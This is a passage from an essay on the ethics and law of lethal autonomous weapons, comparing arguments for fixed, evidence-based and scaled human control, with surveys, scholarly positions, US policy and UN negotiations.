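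Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a related argument from motives in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). Suppose a soldier obeys every rule but kills out of racial hatred. Most people think something is wrong with sending him to fight, even if he hits exactly the targets a better soldier would, because he kills for the wrong reasons. A machine cannot kill for the right reasons either, because it does not act for reasons at all.

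This argument seems to apply to too many cases. Many soldiers shoot because they are frightened or because their friends are shooting, and the law of war does not require better motives. A self-driving car that brakes for a child has no reasons either, and no one thinks the child has been wronged. One reply is that killing needs a justification that braking does not, and that a frightened soldier is at least capable of acting for good reasons. This answers the car example, but not the case of a commander who releases the weapon for an excellent reason, such as stopping rockets from hitting a town. If that reason would justify firing a missile, defenders of the argument have to explain why an autonomous weapon needs a separate reason for each person it kills. I think the argument at most favours people over machines when the results would be about equal.

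### Responsibility that no one can fairly bear

Sparrow made a different argument nine years earlier in *Killer Robots* (2007), which shares its title with Article 36's paper:

1. Armies fight justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths they cause.
2. A truly autonomous weapon makes choices that its programmers and commanders can neither predict nor control, so it is unfair to blame them for those choices.
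3. Blaming the machine is pointless, because nobody can punish it.
4. So nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, and using the weapon is unjust.

Human Rights Watch argues that prosecutors would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine the operator could not understand, and that victims would struggle to sue the machine's developers. The group calls the result an "accountability gap".

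The argument's weak point is its claim about commanders. Officers already answer for risks they knowingly take, and releasing an unpredictable weapon near civilians is such a risk. Roff and Moyes suggest treating autonomous weapons as tools, so that existing rules apply to whoever uses them. Roff has compared advanced weapons with the marine mammals that navies train to find mines. A dolphin makes its own choices, but a handler who neglects its training is guilty of dereliction of duty. Where these rules fall short, Roff and Moyes think states could adapt ideas such as recklessness or strict liability, which holds people liable without proof of fault.

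Sparrow replies that holding commanders liable for choices they did not control is still unfair, even if they accepted the job knowing the terms. How much this objection matters depends on how predictable the weapon is. A commander can answer for what a predictable weapon does, and is at fault for using an unpredictable one at all. The hard case is a weapon between these extremes, such as one that honest tests show picks a wrong target once in 1,000 attacks. If a commander uses it carefully and it hits a school bus, nobody has been negligent or decided to hit the bus.

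The same could happen with a missile whose fin breaks, and most people would call that an accident. The state can still pay compensation and may be responsible under international law. There is no person to blame, but that is often true in wars fought by people too. Human Rights Watch accepts that soldiers also commit abuses, "sometimes egregiously", but replies that people can understand and face the consequences of what they do. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks such comparisons idealise human soldiers. The responsibility argument is therefore strong against opaque or poorly tested weapons, but weaker against a well-understood weapon with a known error rate.

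### Tracking reasons and tracing to a person

If control is what makes blame fair, it helps to know what control consists of. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from a theory of moral responsibility called guidance control. As Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explains it, people have guidance control over an action if they can reason about it, would change course for ethical reasons, and reach the decision by their own thinking. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for a system of people and machines:

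- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who must be in a position to understand what the system can do and to accept responsibility for it.

An officer might send a loitering munition against a radar beside a country road because the radar guides missiles and the road is empty at that hour. If a bus then broke down next to the radar, the officer would want to call off the attack, so the tracking condition requires the munition to respond to the bus. A munition that senses only radar signals fails this condition, while one that recognises the bus and turns away meets it. The tracing condition depends on what people knew. It is met if the officer understood that the munition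 could not detect vehicles and accepted that risk. It is not met if the officer knew only which button to press and nobody else involved had understood the danger.

Neither condition requires a person to approve the strike, so this account only partly supports the view that human control should be a fixed principle. An officer who approves every target by reflex might satisfy neither condition. A machine that notices more of what its users care about would track their reasons better than an ordinary bomb. In Devitt's example, a child walks into a targeted building after launch, and it seems good if the weapon can abort by itself. Devitt suggests that machines' faster and fuller knowledge could sometimes justify using them.

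Supporters of a ban argue that machines cannot follow the reasoning the law requires about necessity, distinction and proportionality, or adapt when morally important facts change. Better machines could make this claim false. Tracing, the requirement that a weapon's actions be traceable to a person who understands it, is harder to satisfy through better performance, because a machine may become more accurate and more opaque at the same time. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, an essay on the ICRC's blog that does not represent the organisation's position, questions whether people can keep real moral agency over weapons whose workings they cannot follow and which act too fast for them to step in. Someone might still be liable under a legal definition of control, but that would not mean they had made the decision.

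### Law that speaks to people

The legal argument starts from the wording of Additional Protocol I:

1. Article 57 places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and these are people.
2. The duty calls for judgement about each attack, including whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.
3. A machine has no legal duties and cannot make that judgement on a person's behalf.
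4. So if a weapon goes from one attack to the next by itself, nobody has carried out the duty.

Few lawyers would dispute the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the second, which Roff and Moyes infer. They think the drafters meant people to judge each attack individually. But in 1977 the drafters had little reason to consider any alternative, and the text specifies who must take care without requiring them to do so at the last moment. An officer who studies an area and then releases a weapon there has also planned an attack. The text is also consistent with Sari's account of verification, in which people set the criteria and the machine applies them.

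Roff and Moyes answer part of this well. If states may stretch "attack" to cover everything a weapon does in a week, they can claim to obey the law even though nobody has judged any particular strike. A general promise to comply with the law would not prevent that. Their argument supports limits on how much one human decision can cover, but it doesn't show that each decision must always cover only one strike.

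Human Rights Watch also relies on human rights law, which governs police as well as soldiers. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, and a machine would be poor at reading a frightened person's behaviour or talking someone into putting down a knife. The group cites the UN Human Rights Committee, which in 2019 advised against developing autonomous weapons that lack "human compassion and judgment". The committee made an exception for weapons whose use has been shown to respect the right to life, so its position depends partly on evidence.

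Any argument from existing law is also limited because states can change the law by treaty. To show that states should never let machines make these judgements, one has to explain why a person's judgement matters apart from its accuracy, and that leads back to dignity and responsibility.

### Public conscience

The Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference, deals with gaps in the law of war. In the version in Additional Protocol I, people in situations that no treaty covers remain under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners apply it to autonomous weapons roughly as follows:

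1. Where treaties are silent, public conscience limits how armies may fight.
2. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.
3. Public conscience condemns killing by machines without human control.
4. So such killing is already unlawful, or states ought at least to make it so.

Lawyers disagree about the first premise. Some read the Martens Clause as an independent source of law, and others as a reminder that custom still applies where no treaty covers the case. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not find those weapons unlawful in every circumstance, despite decades of public protest against them.

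For the third premise, campaigners have pointed to opinion polls. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) cites Ipsos surveys from 2019 and 2020 in which more than three in five people opposed weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports more complicated results from a newer survey. Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026 from 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Finland, China and Taiwan. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

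Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. Three uses were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes. The other three were finding targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The autonomous system got the lowest rating in every country. Support also fell more steeply from supervised to fully autonomous use for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones.

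Even so, the average rating for the autonomous system fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. (Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5, but it is 4.) In the other eight countries, the average response was neutral or leaned slightly towards accepting the system.

The survey also measured principled opposition directly, by asking whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. Across all six uses, agreement with these statements barely predicted support for military AI. The standardised coefficient, which puts different predictors on a common scale, was −0.02. For the autonomous lethal system alone it was −0.17, in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Believing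 that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor in both cases, at 0.63 and 0.74. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, and most of it was between people in the same country.

These results are evidence of widespread unease about machines that kill without supervision, but poor evidence that humanity's conscience forbids them. The question was about a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect more opposition to an offensive one. The sample left out Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India and other countries where people may have more direct reasons to care. Respondents also weren't told how often the machine would hit civilians, so the survey can't show whether they would change their minds if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

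Governments can learn from public opinion what their citizens will accept, and a stable, informed consensus might help to show what public conscience requires. But public opinion cannot settle whether a practice is wrong, since majorities have been comfortable with some terrible ones. Campaigners who base their case on conscience also risk having to concede part of it if opinion turns against them.

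### If the machine never made a mistake

Nobody is close to building an autonomous weapon that never attacks a protected person, never causes excessive harm to civilians and always recognises surrender. But imagining one helps to separate objections to autonomous weapons as such from objections to those that work badly.

| Objection | Against a perfectly accurate machine |
|---|---|
| Nobody considers the person who dies | Keeps its full force |
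| The machine cannot kill for the right reasons | Keeps whatever force it had |
| Nobody can fairly take the blame | Loses most of its force, because there are no wrongful deaths to blame anyone for |
| The machine does not track its users' reasons | Fails as far as those reasons concern lawful targets and civilian harm |
| Nobody understands the weapon well enough to answer for it | Survives, since a weapon can be accurate and opaque |
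| The law requires a person's judgement | Survives only if the law cares who judges as well as whether the judgement is right |
| Public conscience forbids it | Unknown, because it depends on why people object |
| The machine misreads behaviour or learns biases from its data | Fails |

Fears that such weapons would make wars more frequent could also persist even if the technology improved. Human Rights Watch doubts that machines will ever understand people as well as humans do, but says that their use as weapons would violate human dignity even if they did.

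A fixed principle of human control therefore depends most on the argument from dignity. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would kill six civilians by mistake and a machine would kill two. Someone who treats human control as absolute has to send the soldiers, and should be able to explain this to the families of the four additional civilians killed. They could send the machine if they treated dignity as one weighty reason among others, but they would then have to say how many lives a human decision is worth, and would need casualty figures to apply the answer.

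The responsibility argument remains strong in practice because armies could not know that a weapon was perfect. They would have to infer its accuracy from tests, and conditions in the war might differ. This uncertainty is a good reason to demand that somebody understand the weapon and answer for its use, though evidence can strengthen or weaken that reason.

### What campaigners now demand

Human Rights Watch helped to found Stop Killer Robots, and the two groups make largely the same demands. Both want a treaty covering every weapon that selects and attacks targets based on sensor data. Human Rights Watch wants it to apply to policing as well as war, and to include a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that operate without such control or that target people. It would regulate all other autonomous weapons, with rules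 on, for example, how well operators must understand them, where and for how long they may operate, and what they may attack.

According to Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies*, the first ban would cover, for example, weapons whose area or running time nobody can limit and weapons that could change their type of target during an operation without human approval. The second ban would apply even to weapons under human control, because the campaign considers it dehumanising to process people, whether civilians or soldiers, through sensors. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposals overlap with these demands.

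By the campaign's count, 130 countries support a binding treaty, though a government can want a treaty without accepting human control as a fixed principle. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) urged states to agree in November to start negotiating. They did not, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Human Rights Watch wants negotiations in a forum that decides by vote, where a single state could not block them.

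The ban on targeting people follows more from the argument about dignity than from any idea of control, and dignity makes its boundary hard to draw. The treaty would forbid a sentry gun that recognises human shapes but could allow, under rules, a weapon that recognises tanks, even though the tank's crew would also die because a sensor reading matched a profile. Campaigners can reply that a tank is almost always a military target, whereas a human shape reveals little about whether someone is a soldier, a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. That is a sound reason to treat the two weapons differently, but it concerns the risk of mistakes rather than dignity.

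## The case for letting evidence decide

If a gun that targets people is worse than a weapon that targets tanks mainly because it makes more mistakes, a sufficiently accurate gun might be acceptable. Supporters of the empirical view accept this conclusion and apply it to every weapon. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In choosing how people and machines should share the work of an attack, wrongful deaths matter most.
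2. Human fighters cause many wrongful deaths through fear, anger, fatigue and error.
3. For some tasks, an arrangement with less human control may cause fewer, while serving the same lawful military purpose.
4. If so, insisting on human control costs lives.

The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made an early version of this case in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argued that a ban would avoid the dangers of autonomous weapons but would also rule out machines that might spare civilians.

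The argument doesn't support any particular weapon until there is evidence about it. Christof Heyns (2017) rejected the argument even for imagined fully autonomous weapons that clearly surpassed human targeting and could save many lives, because he held that the rights to life and dignity would still forbid them. He could therefore agree that soldiers make many mistakes and that machines might make fewer, since the disagreement is over whether wrongful deaths matter most. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, calls it ethically problematic to reject weapons that would kill fewer civilians and cause soldiers less needless suffering.

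### How soldiers go wrong

Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* lists reasons why troops commit war crimes. They want revenge after heavy losses, they have learned to despise the enemy, their orders are unclear, or their superiors want a high body count. Some are young and badly trained, and some enjoy the power to kill. Arkin concludes that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it.

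Honest mistakes also kill civilians. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), Larry Lewis of the American research organisation CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Lewis recalls an observer at the UN talks who worried that an autonomous weapon could not tell when an apparent attacker was mentally ill. But in several cases in Afghanistan, soldiers killed people who seemed to threaten them and learned only later that the dead had been mentally ill or impaired.

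Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger out of the decision. Psychologists have found that bias, exhaustion and stress distort people's decisions, especially in danger. His argument is a fair reply to anyone who rejects machines for faults that soldiers share. But evidence that soldiers can decide badly does not show how often they do or whether any machine would do better.

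### What a machine might do better

Arkin gives six reasons for hope. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed. It could carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that penetrates walls. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin links this failing to the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can also combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, a robot serving alongside soldiers could report their violations, and its presence might discourage them.

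Several of these advantages don't require an autonomous weapon. A remotely piloted robot is just as expendable, a human operator can use better sensors, and a robot can report crimes without being allowed to fire. The case for letting the machine choose targets rests on speed, steadiness and freedom from preconceptions. The last of these is doubtful, because a program trained on data from one war may misinterpret events in another.

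Arkin is more cautious than many people who cite this work. Arkin describes the Georgia Tech research that produced the ethical governor as "baby-steps" and expects machines to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily". In a later article, Arkin would confine autonomous weapons to high-intensity war between states and to specialised missions, such as guarding a perimeter or finding snipers. These missions also include clearing rooms, which does not seem an easy case when a family might be inside.

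The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks, describes five ways to reduce the risk to civilians:

- Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves when they are no longer needed.
- Software can search hours of surveillance video and alert commanders to civilians.
- Better modelling can predict what a bomb will do to nearby buildings and people.
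- Automated targeting can make weapons more accurate, so that armies fire fewer of them or use smaller warheads.
- Robots and defensive weapons can reduce the need for troops to fire back at once.

The paper's best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of missions against it over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. This is good evidence for the value of accurate bombs, but people chose the bridge as the target every time. In most of the other examples, a person also chooses the target. One exception is a bomb that releases smaller munitions, each of which uses its own sensors to find a tank or armoured vehicle.

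The point about self-defence is more interesting, because the machine's autonomy gives people more time to think. If an automatic gun destroys incoming rockets, the troops under attack do not have to shell the launch site immediately, and an officer can check who else is there. The American paper therefore makes a good case for particular uses of automation, but it does not compare how well people and machines choose targets. It still concludes that states should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it. The United States (2020) later proposed that the UN talks begin work on a catalogue of such uses, and offered the same five as examples.

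### Fairness as well as totals

Arkin's reasoning seems to imply that the option with fewer deaths is always the right one. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without relying on that rule. They start from just war theory, in which people have rights that a lower death toll does not override.

They answer Sparrow's argument about responsibility by saying that officers and politicians who send out a machine that is not fully competent are responsible for the people it kills, just as a warlord who arms children is responsible for the people the children kill.

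Other failures are nobody's fault, such as the collapse of a properly built bridge in a once-in-300-years flood. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system must be. Designers, regulators and users can be at fault for failures that this level of reliability should have prevented, but not for others.

Sending robots to fight raises a question of fairness, because it keeps an army's own soldiers safe while enemy civilians bear the risk of malfunctions. Simpson and Müller examine this question using an imaginary population of 20 million, in which each person starts with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

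| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people and expose the rest | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

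Protecting most people at the expense of the rest leads to fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk, but a million people then face five times their original danger for the benefit of others. Simpson and Müller consider that unfair. Removing the risk for half the population is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. They think autonomous weapons can be like this last policy, with the attacker's soldiers escaping the risk altogether and enemy civilians facing less of it than they would from an all-human army.

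The comparison assumes that soldiers would otherwise have attacked. If a government attacks only because it has robots, civilians face a risk they would not have faced without them. Simpson and Müller acknowledge this difficulty and say that their conditions are necessary for using such weapons justly, but are not enough to show that using them is right overall.

### Better than what?

"Fewer wrongful deaths" could mean fewer than average soldiers cause, fewer than the best available arrangement causes, or fewer than a fixed limit. Under Heller's test, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and the state that wants to use it must prove this. Arkin sets a similar test and adds that the weapon must not be worse at the mission.

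These standards can lead to different verdicts. The invented cases below compare wrongful deaths per 1,000 engagements on the same mission. The best alternative might be a weapon that has the same sensors but needs a rested officer to approve each attack.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average soldiers | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Best alternative | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapon | 12 | 6 | 12 |
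| Fixed limit | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Better than average soldiers? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better than the best alternative? | No | Yes | No |
| Within the limit? | Yes | No | Yes |

In case A, the weapon is safer than average soldiers and stays within the limit, but choosing it over the officer's approval would lead to four more deaths per 1,000 engagements. In case B, the weapon is the safest option, but it and every alternative exceed the limit, so a consistent regulator would have to stop the soldiers too. If the attacks will go ahead anyway, banning only the machine would increase the harm. In case C, the weapon meets a generous limit although it wrongly kills more people than the soldiers it replaces.

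The argument that autonomous weapons reduce casualties requires comparing them with the best alternative. In case A, requiring human control saves lives even though the average soldier does worse than the machine. Doing better than the average soldier is a minimum standard, and a low one if the average includes exhausted or vengeful troops. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* sets a higher standard, which is how a "responsible combatant" would act.

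Fixed limits are familiar from the regulation of medicines, where an authority might allow a drug to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. Simpson and Müller use this example to show that a single bad result does not reveal whether a product is within its limit. Their own standard for weapons is not a fixed number, however. It consists of two tests, and the weapon must pass the stricter one. Let *r*₁ be enemy civilians' risk of unjust death from an all-human force, and *r*₂ their risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons:

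*r*₂ < *r*₁, and *r*₂ is as low as technology allows

The weapon in case A passes the first test but probably fails the second, since requiring an officer's approval would lower the risk. The tests also cover the risk from the whole force, so the number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. Suppose soldiers make 1,000 attacks and cause 20 wrongful deaths. If robots cause 12 wrongful deaths per 1,000 attacks, but commanders order 2,000 attacks because losing a robot matters less than losing a soldier, the robots cause 24 wrongful deaths and fail.

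### When evidence favours more human control

On the empirical view, the evidence could favour either human control or autonomy. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) asks what people want human control for. The aim may be safety, accuracy, having someone to hold responsible, or respect for the dignity of the person under attack, and these aims can require people in different places. If the aim is safety and a weapon makes fewer mistakes when a person confirms each target, Davidovic thinks the person obviously has to stay, but doubts that there is a moral reason to add one if the weapon works as well or better alone.

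Davidovic compares a soldier who targets one man with a defence system that attacks anyone matching the same description. The man is in enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. Davidovic sees no moral difference if the information is equally good in both cases. But the soldier can see what the man does next. A description written an hour earlier would be equally good only if it allowed for the possibility that the man drops the launcher and raises his hands.

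Davidovic also worries that some human control is an illusion. Developers test weapons together with their operators, and when the pair does badly, the developers often change what the operator sees. Davidovic imagines operators who distrust correct recommendations whenever something resembling a school bus appears beside the target. The developers remove the distracting object from the screen, and the operators begin to accept the recommendations. The pair's accuracy improves, but the operators' agreement is no longer an independent check. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exert control, because policies need to specify which ones they require.

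Lewis's study shows how evidence can support more human work. Lewis wants the UN talks to concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks instead of on who pulls the trigger. But the best remedy Lewis found in Afghanistan was more human preparation before an operation, including studying normal civilian life. Civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the missions. Lewis concludes that human judgement throughout the targeting process remains essential to autonomous weapons.

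Heller writes that "we want humans in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons", and out of it if we can. This is too simple for weapons that are reliable at some tasks and poor at others, because a person who is worse than the machine on average may still catch the mistakes it tends to make.

In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused on empirical grounds to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most capable AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run them. He added that the necessary safeguards did not exist and that the company had offered to help make the systems more reliable. A company that objected on principle would have had no reason to offer that help. Anthropic's stated objection was that the systems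 were unreliable, so better evidence could remove it.

### The promised machine may never exist

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, call the promise of these weapons "often wildly overstated and overhyped". The legal scholar Marta Bo, another of Heller's critics, points out that an accuracy rate measured on one set of data may not hold in a new war. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare machines' targeting errors with people's when statistics on people's errors are lacking.

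Heller replies that armies can't prepare soldiers for every situation either. Machines can rehearse many more situations than soldiers can, and no exercise can give soldiers a realistic fear of death. Heller also cites statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot, although these are weak evidence of whether soldiers choose the right people to shoot at. If machines never match soldiers, Heller's standard permits no autonomous weapons, and Heller promises to join the campaign for a ban. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) adds that a ban based on current technology makes little sense if the technology may improve.

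This answers the logical objection, because the argument is only about what would follow if the machine existed. Governments may still field a weapon based on forecasts of how it will perform, and its mistakes may then come all at once. One soldier's misjudgement usually affects only what that soldier does, while a software fault can recur in every copy of a weapon, so two arrangements with the same average error rate may do very different amounts of harm on their worst days. Miller (2025) recommends a precautionary principle for technology that nobody fully understands, and holds leaders who ignore it morally responsible for the results. Arkin supports a moratorium until autonomous weapons meet international standards. Both positions are compatible with letting evidence decide, provided that armies wait for the evidence before fielding these weapons.

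### "Least harm" already contains moral choices

People have to decide whose harm counts, and how much, before they can say which arrangement does less harm. Simpson and Müller assume that soldiers may not increase the danger to enemy civilians to protect themselves, but they cite others who disagree. Arkin's condition that the mission must not suffer gives weight to military success as well as to harm.

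A machine's instructions can also hide a bad choice of weights. Miller writes that Israel seems to use targeting systems in Gaza with an extremely permissive, crudely numerical version of proportionality, under which an attack on one suspected fighter may put tens of civilians at extreme risk. A machine that applied such a rule perfectly would make no errors when measured against that rule.

Supporters of this approach reply that every way of choosing weapons involves moral weights, including a rule that requires human control. People who disagree about the weights can still use the same figures, and if one arrangement does better on every measure, they need not settle their disagreement. In the remaining cases, evidence can decide only after people have chosen the weights. They should choose them openly and before seeing the results, or each side will choose weights that favour the weapon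 it prefers.

The count should also include deaths in wars that would not otherwise happen. A government that expects few casualties, among its own soldiers or among civilians, may be readier to fight. Heller calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, but answers that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect. That is a reason to count those deaths for other weapons too, since they also result from the choice of weapon.

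### A permission that is hard to withdraw

Simpson and Müller note that people find it easier to forgo a future benefit than to give up one they already have. An army that has replaced its gun crews with machines can't easily bring the crews back if a study of the machines gives poor results. Anderson and Waxman, quoted by Heller, call the gradual deployment of autonomous weapons "inevitable".

Public resistance may also weaken. Simpson and Müller expect people's horror of killing by robots to fade with familiarity, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. They offer this as a reply to the argument from dignity, but fading horror would also reduce the pressure to withdraw a weapon that performs worse than its tests indicated.

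Supporters of the empirical view can answer that permission should be narrow and temporary. A licence could cover one weapon in one setting and lapse unless new evidence supported renewing it. Lewis suggests starting where civilians are rare or easy to identify, such as under water, and moving to harder settings only after learning from the easier ones. States have also given up weapons they already used, as many states did with anti-personnel mines under the 1997 Ottawa Treaty. Still, a government at war with an enemy that uses autonomous weapons is unlikely to let its own licence expire. The objection is therefore a strong reason to demand good evidence before the first deployment, but not a reason to reject deployment whatever the evidence shows.

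### Lawful conduct is more than low casualties

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, but a count of civilian deaths would not include the soldiers killed.

A measure of harm can easily include attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are wounded, by counting every wrongful engagement. Breaches of duties about how the attacker reaches a decision are harder to count. Proportionality depends on expected harm, so a reckless strike can be unlawful even if everyone nearby survives by luck, and a careful one can be lawful even if it kills a family nobody could have known was there.

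Miller doubts that a machine can make such judgements, because it can follow only non-moral substitutes for moral rules, such as an instruction to shoot only at armed two-legged figures in light blue uniforms with no other figures close by. Miller thinks no such substitute is likely to reliably match the judgements of competent soldiers. Heller replies that the law relies mostly on visible facts. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he does not intend to fight, and one who wants to surrender has not surrendered until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

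Heller's reply works better for distinction than for proportionality. Supporters of the empirical view can accept this if they require every arrangement to comply with the law and use evidence to choose among the arrangements that comply. Lewis goes further and suggests that using autonomous weapons may itself become one of the feasible precautions required by Article 57 if it leads to fewer mistaken attacks than using other weapons.

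Obeying the rules is not enough, either. Lewis cites a study which found that early self-driving cars were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. They obeyed the rules of the road but did not anticipate other people's bad driving. A weapon that attacked only what the law permits could likewise kill civilians whom a more cautious arrangement would have spared.

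## Human control scaled to the circumstances

A warship's gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea and a drone that hunts gunmen through a town both choose their own targets, but hardly anyone would ask for the same supervision of each. Under the scaled view, the control required varies with the circumstances, but some human control is always required, even if a machine does better alone. Supporters of the empirical view might remove people altogether in that case. Supporters of the scaled view also accept that a decision made well before an attack can sometimes be enough control, which the strictest defenders of a fixed principle deny.

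Many governments at the United Nations talks now speak of scaling human control to the circumstances. They agree far less about who should decide what the circumstances require and whether anyone could tell a government that it had decided wrongly.

### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini begin by giving the person in control three jobs: to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, to be someone a court can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. Their "if-then" rules then set a level of control for each kind of mission. The strictest control applies by default unless a rule allows something looser, and states can create exceptions only by international agreement.

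An anti-missile gun is an obvious candidate for an exception. A rule might say that a supervisor with a veto is enough if the weapon defends a crewed ship and fires only at incoming missiles. The target is an object, so a moral agent's decision matters less, and the captain who switches the gun on can answer for the result. A similar rule is hard to imagine for a drone that hunts people, so a person would have to choose each of its targets.

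The default puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants less human control. However, the three jobs of human control can conflict. Tests can show how well a supervisor catches malfunctions, but no test result would make a machine a moral agent. If supervisors made the results of some task worse, the rule-makers would have to choose between fewer deaths and a human decision, and the model has no rule for making that choice. International agreement is also slow, so an army that met a new threat would probably make its own exception first and ask for approval later.

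### A floor under every interpretation

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, is less troubled by vague standards. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), she points out that the phrase gained wide support without any agreement on what it requires, and that an imprecise standard can adapt to technology its drafters did not foresee. But she worries that some interpretations might weaken the protection civilians already have. She therefore proposes that any interpretation must, at a minimum, be consistent with existing humanitarian law.

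Under this legal minimum, a government could not claim control if an officer approved a hundred targets an hour without time to check any, because nobody would have taken feasible precautions. It also could not defend a human-approval rule that made attacks less discriminate. But the minimum works only if states agree on what existing law requires of an attacker who uses a machine, and much of their dispute is about that.

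### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States lets its own armed forces decide how much human control a weapon needs. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that no single level suits every weapon. Judgement can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manually controlling each shot. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and issued a new edition on 25 January 2023, which Sari still cites as American policy in a 2026 working paper.

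The directive pairs this vague phrase with a fairly specific procedure. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before the forces field it. Every autonomous weapon that selects people as targets must go through this review, but the directive exempts some that select only objects, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks.

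This looks like Amoroso and Tamburrini's default with exceptions, but the Pentagon writes the exceptions, grants the approvals and can waive the review when it sees an urgent military need. The officials who decide know the weapons well, and a review leaves a record of who approved what. But nobody outside the government has to agree, and a later administration can rewrite the directive because it is policy, not law.

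### The draft of December 2025, measure by measure

A shared international standard would have to be more explicit. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly urged states to work on one, and its resolution of December 2024 passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. A year later, in resolution 80/57, it reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, while recognising that new technologies could help to protect civilians in certain circumstances. These resolutions do not bind states. The Group of Governmental Experts, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, does the detailed drafting and decides by consensus.

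The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, says that lawful use needs "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures through which states "should" ensure this.

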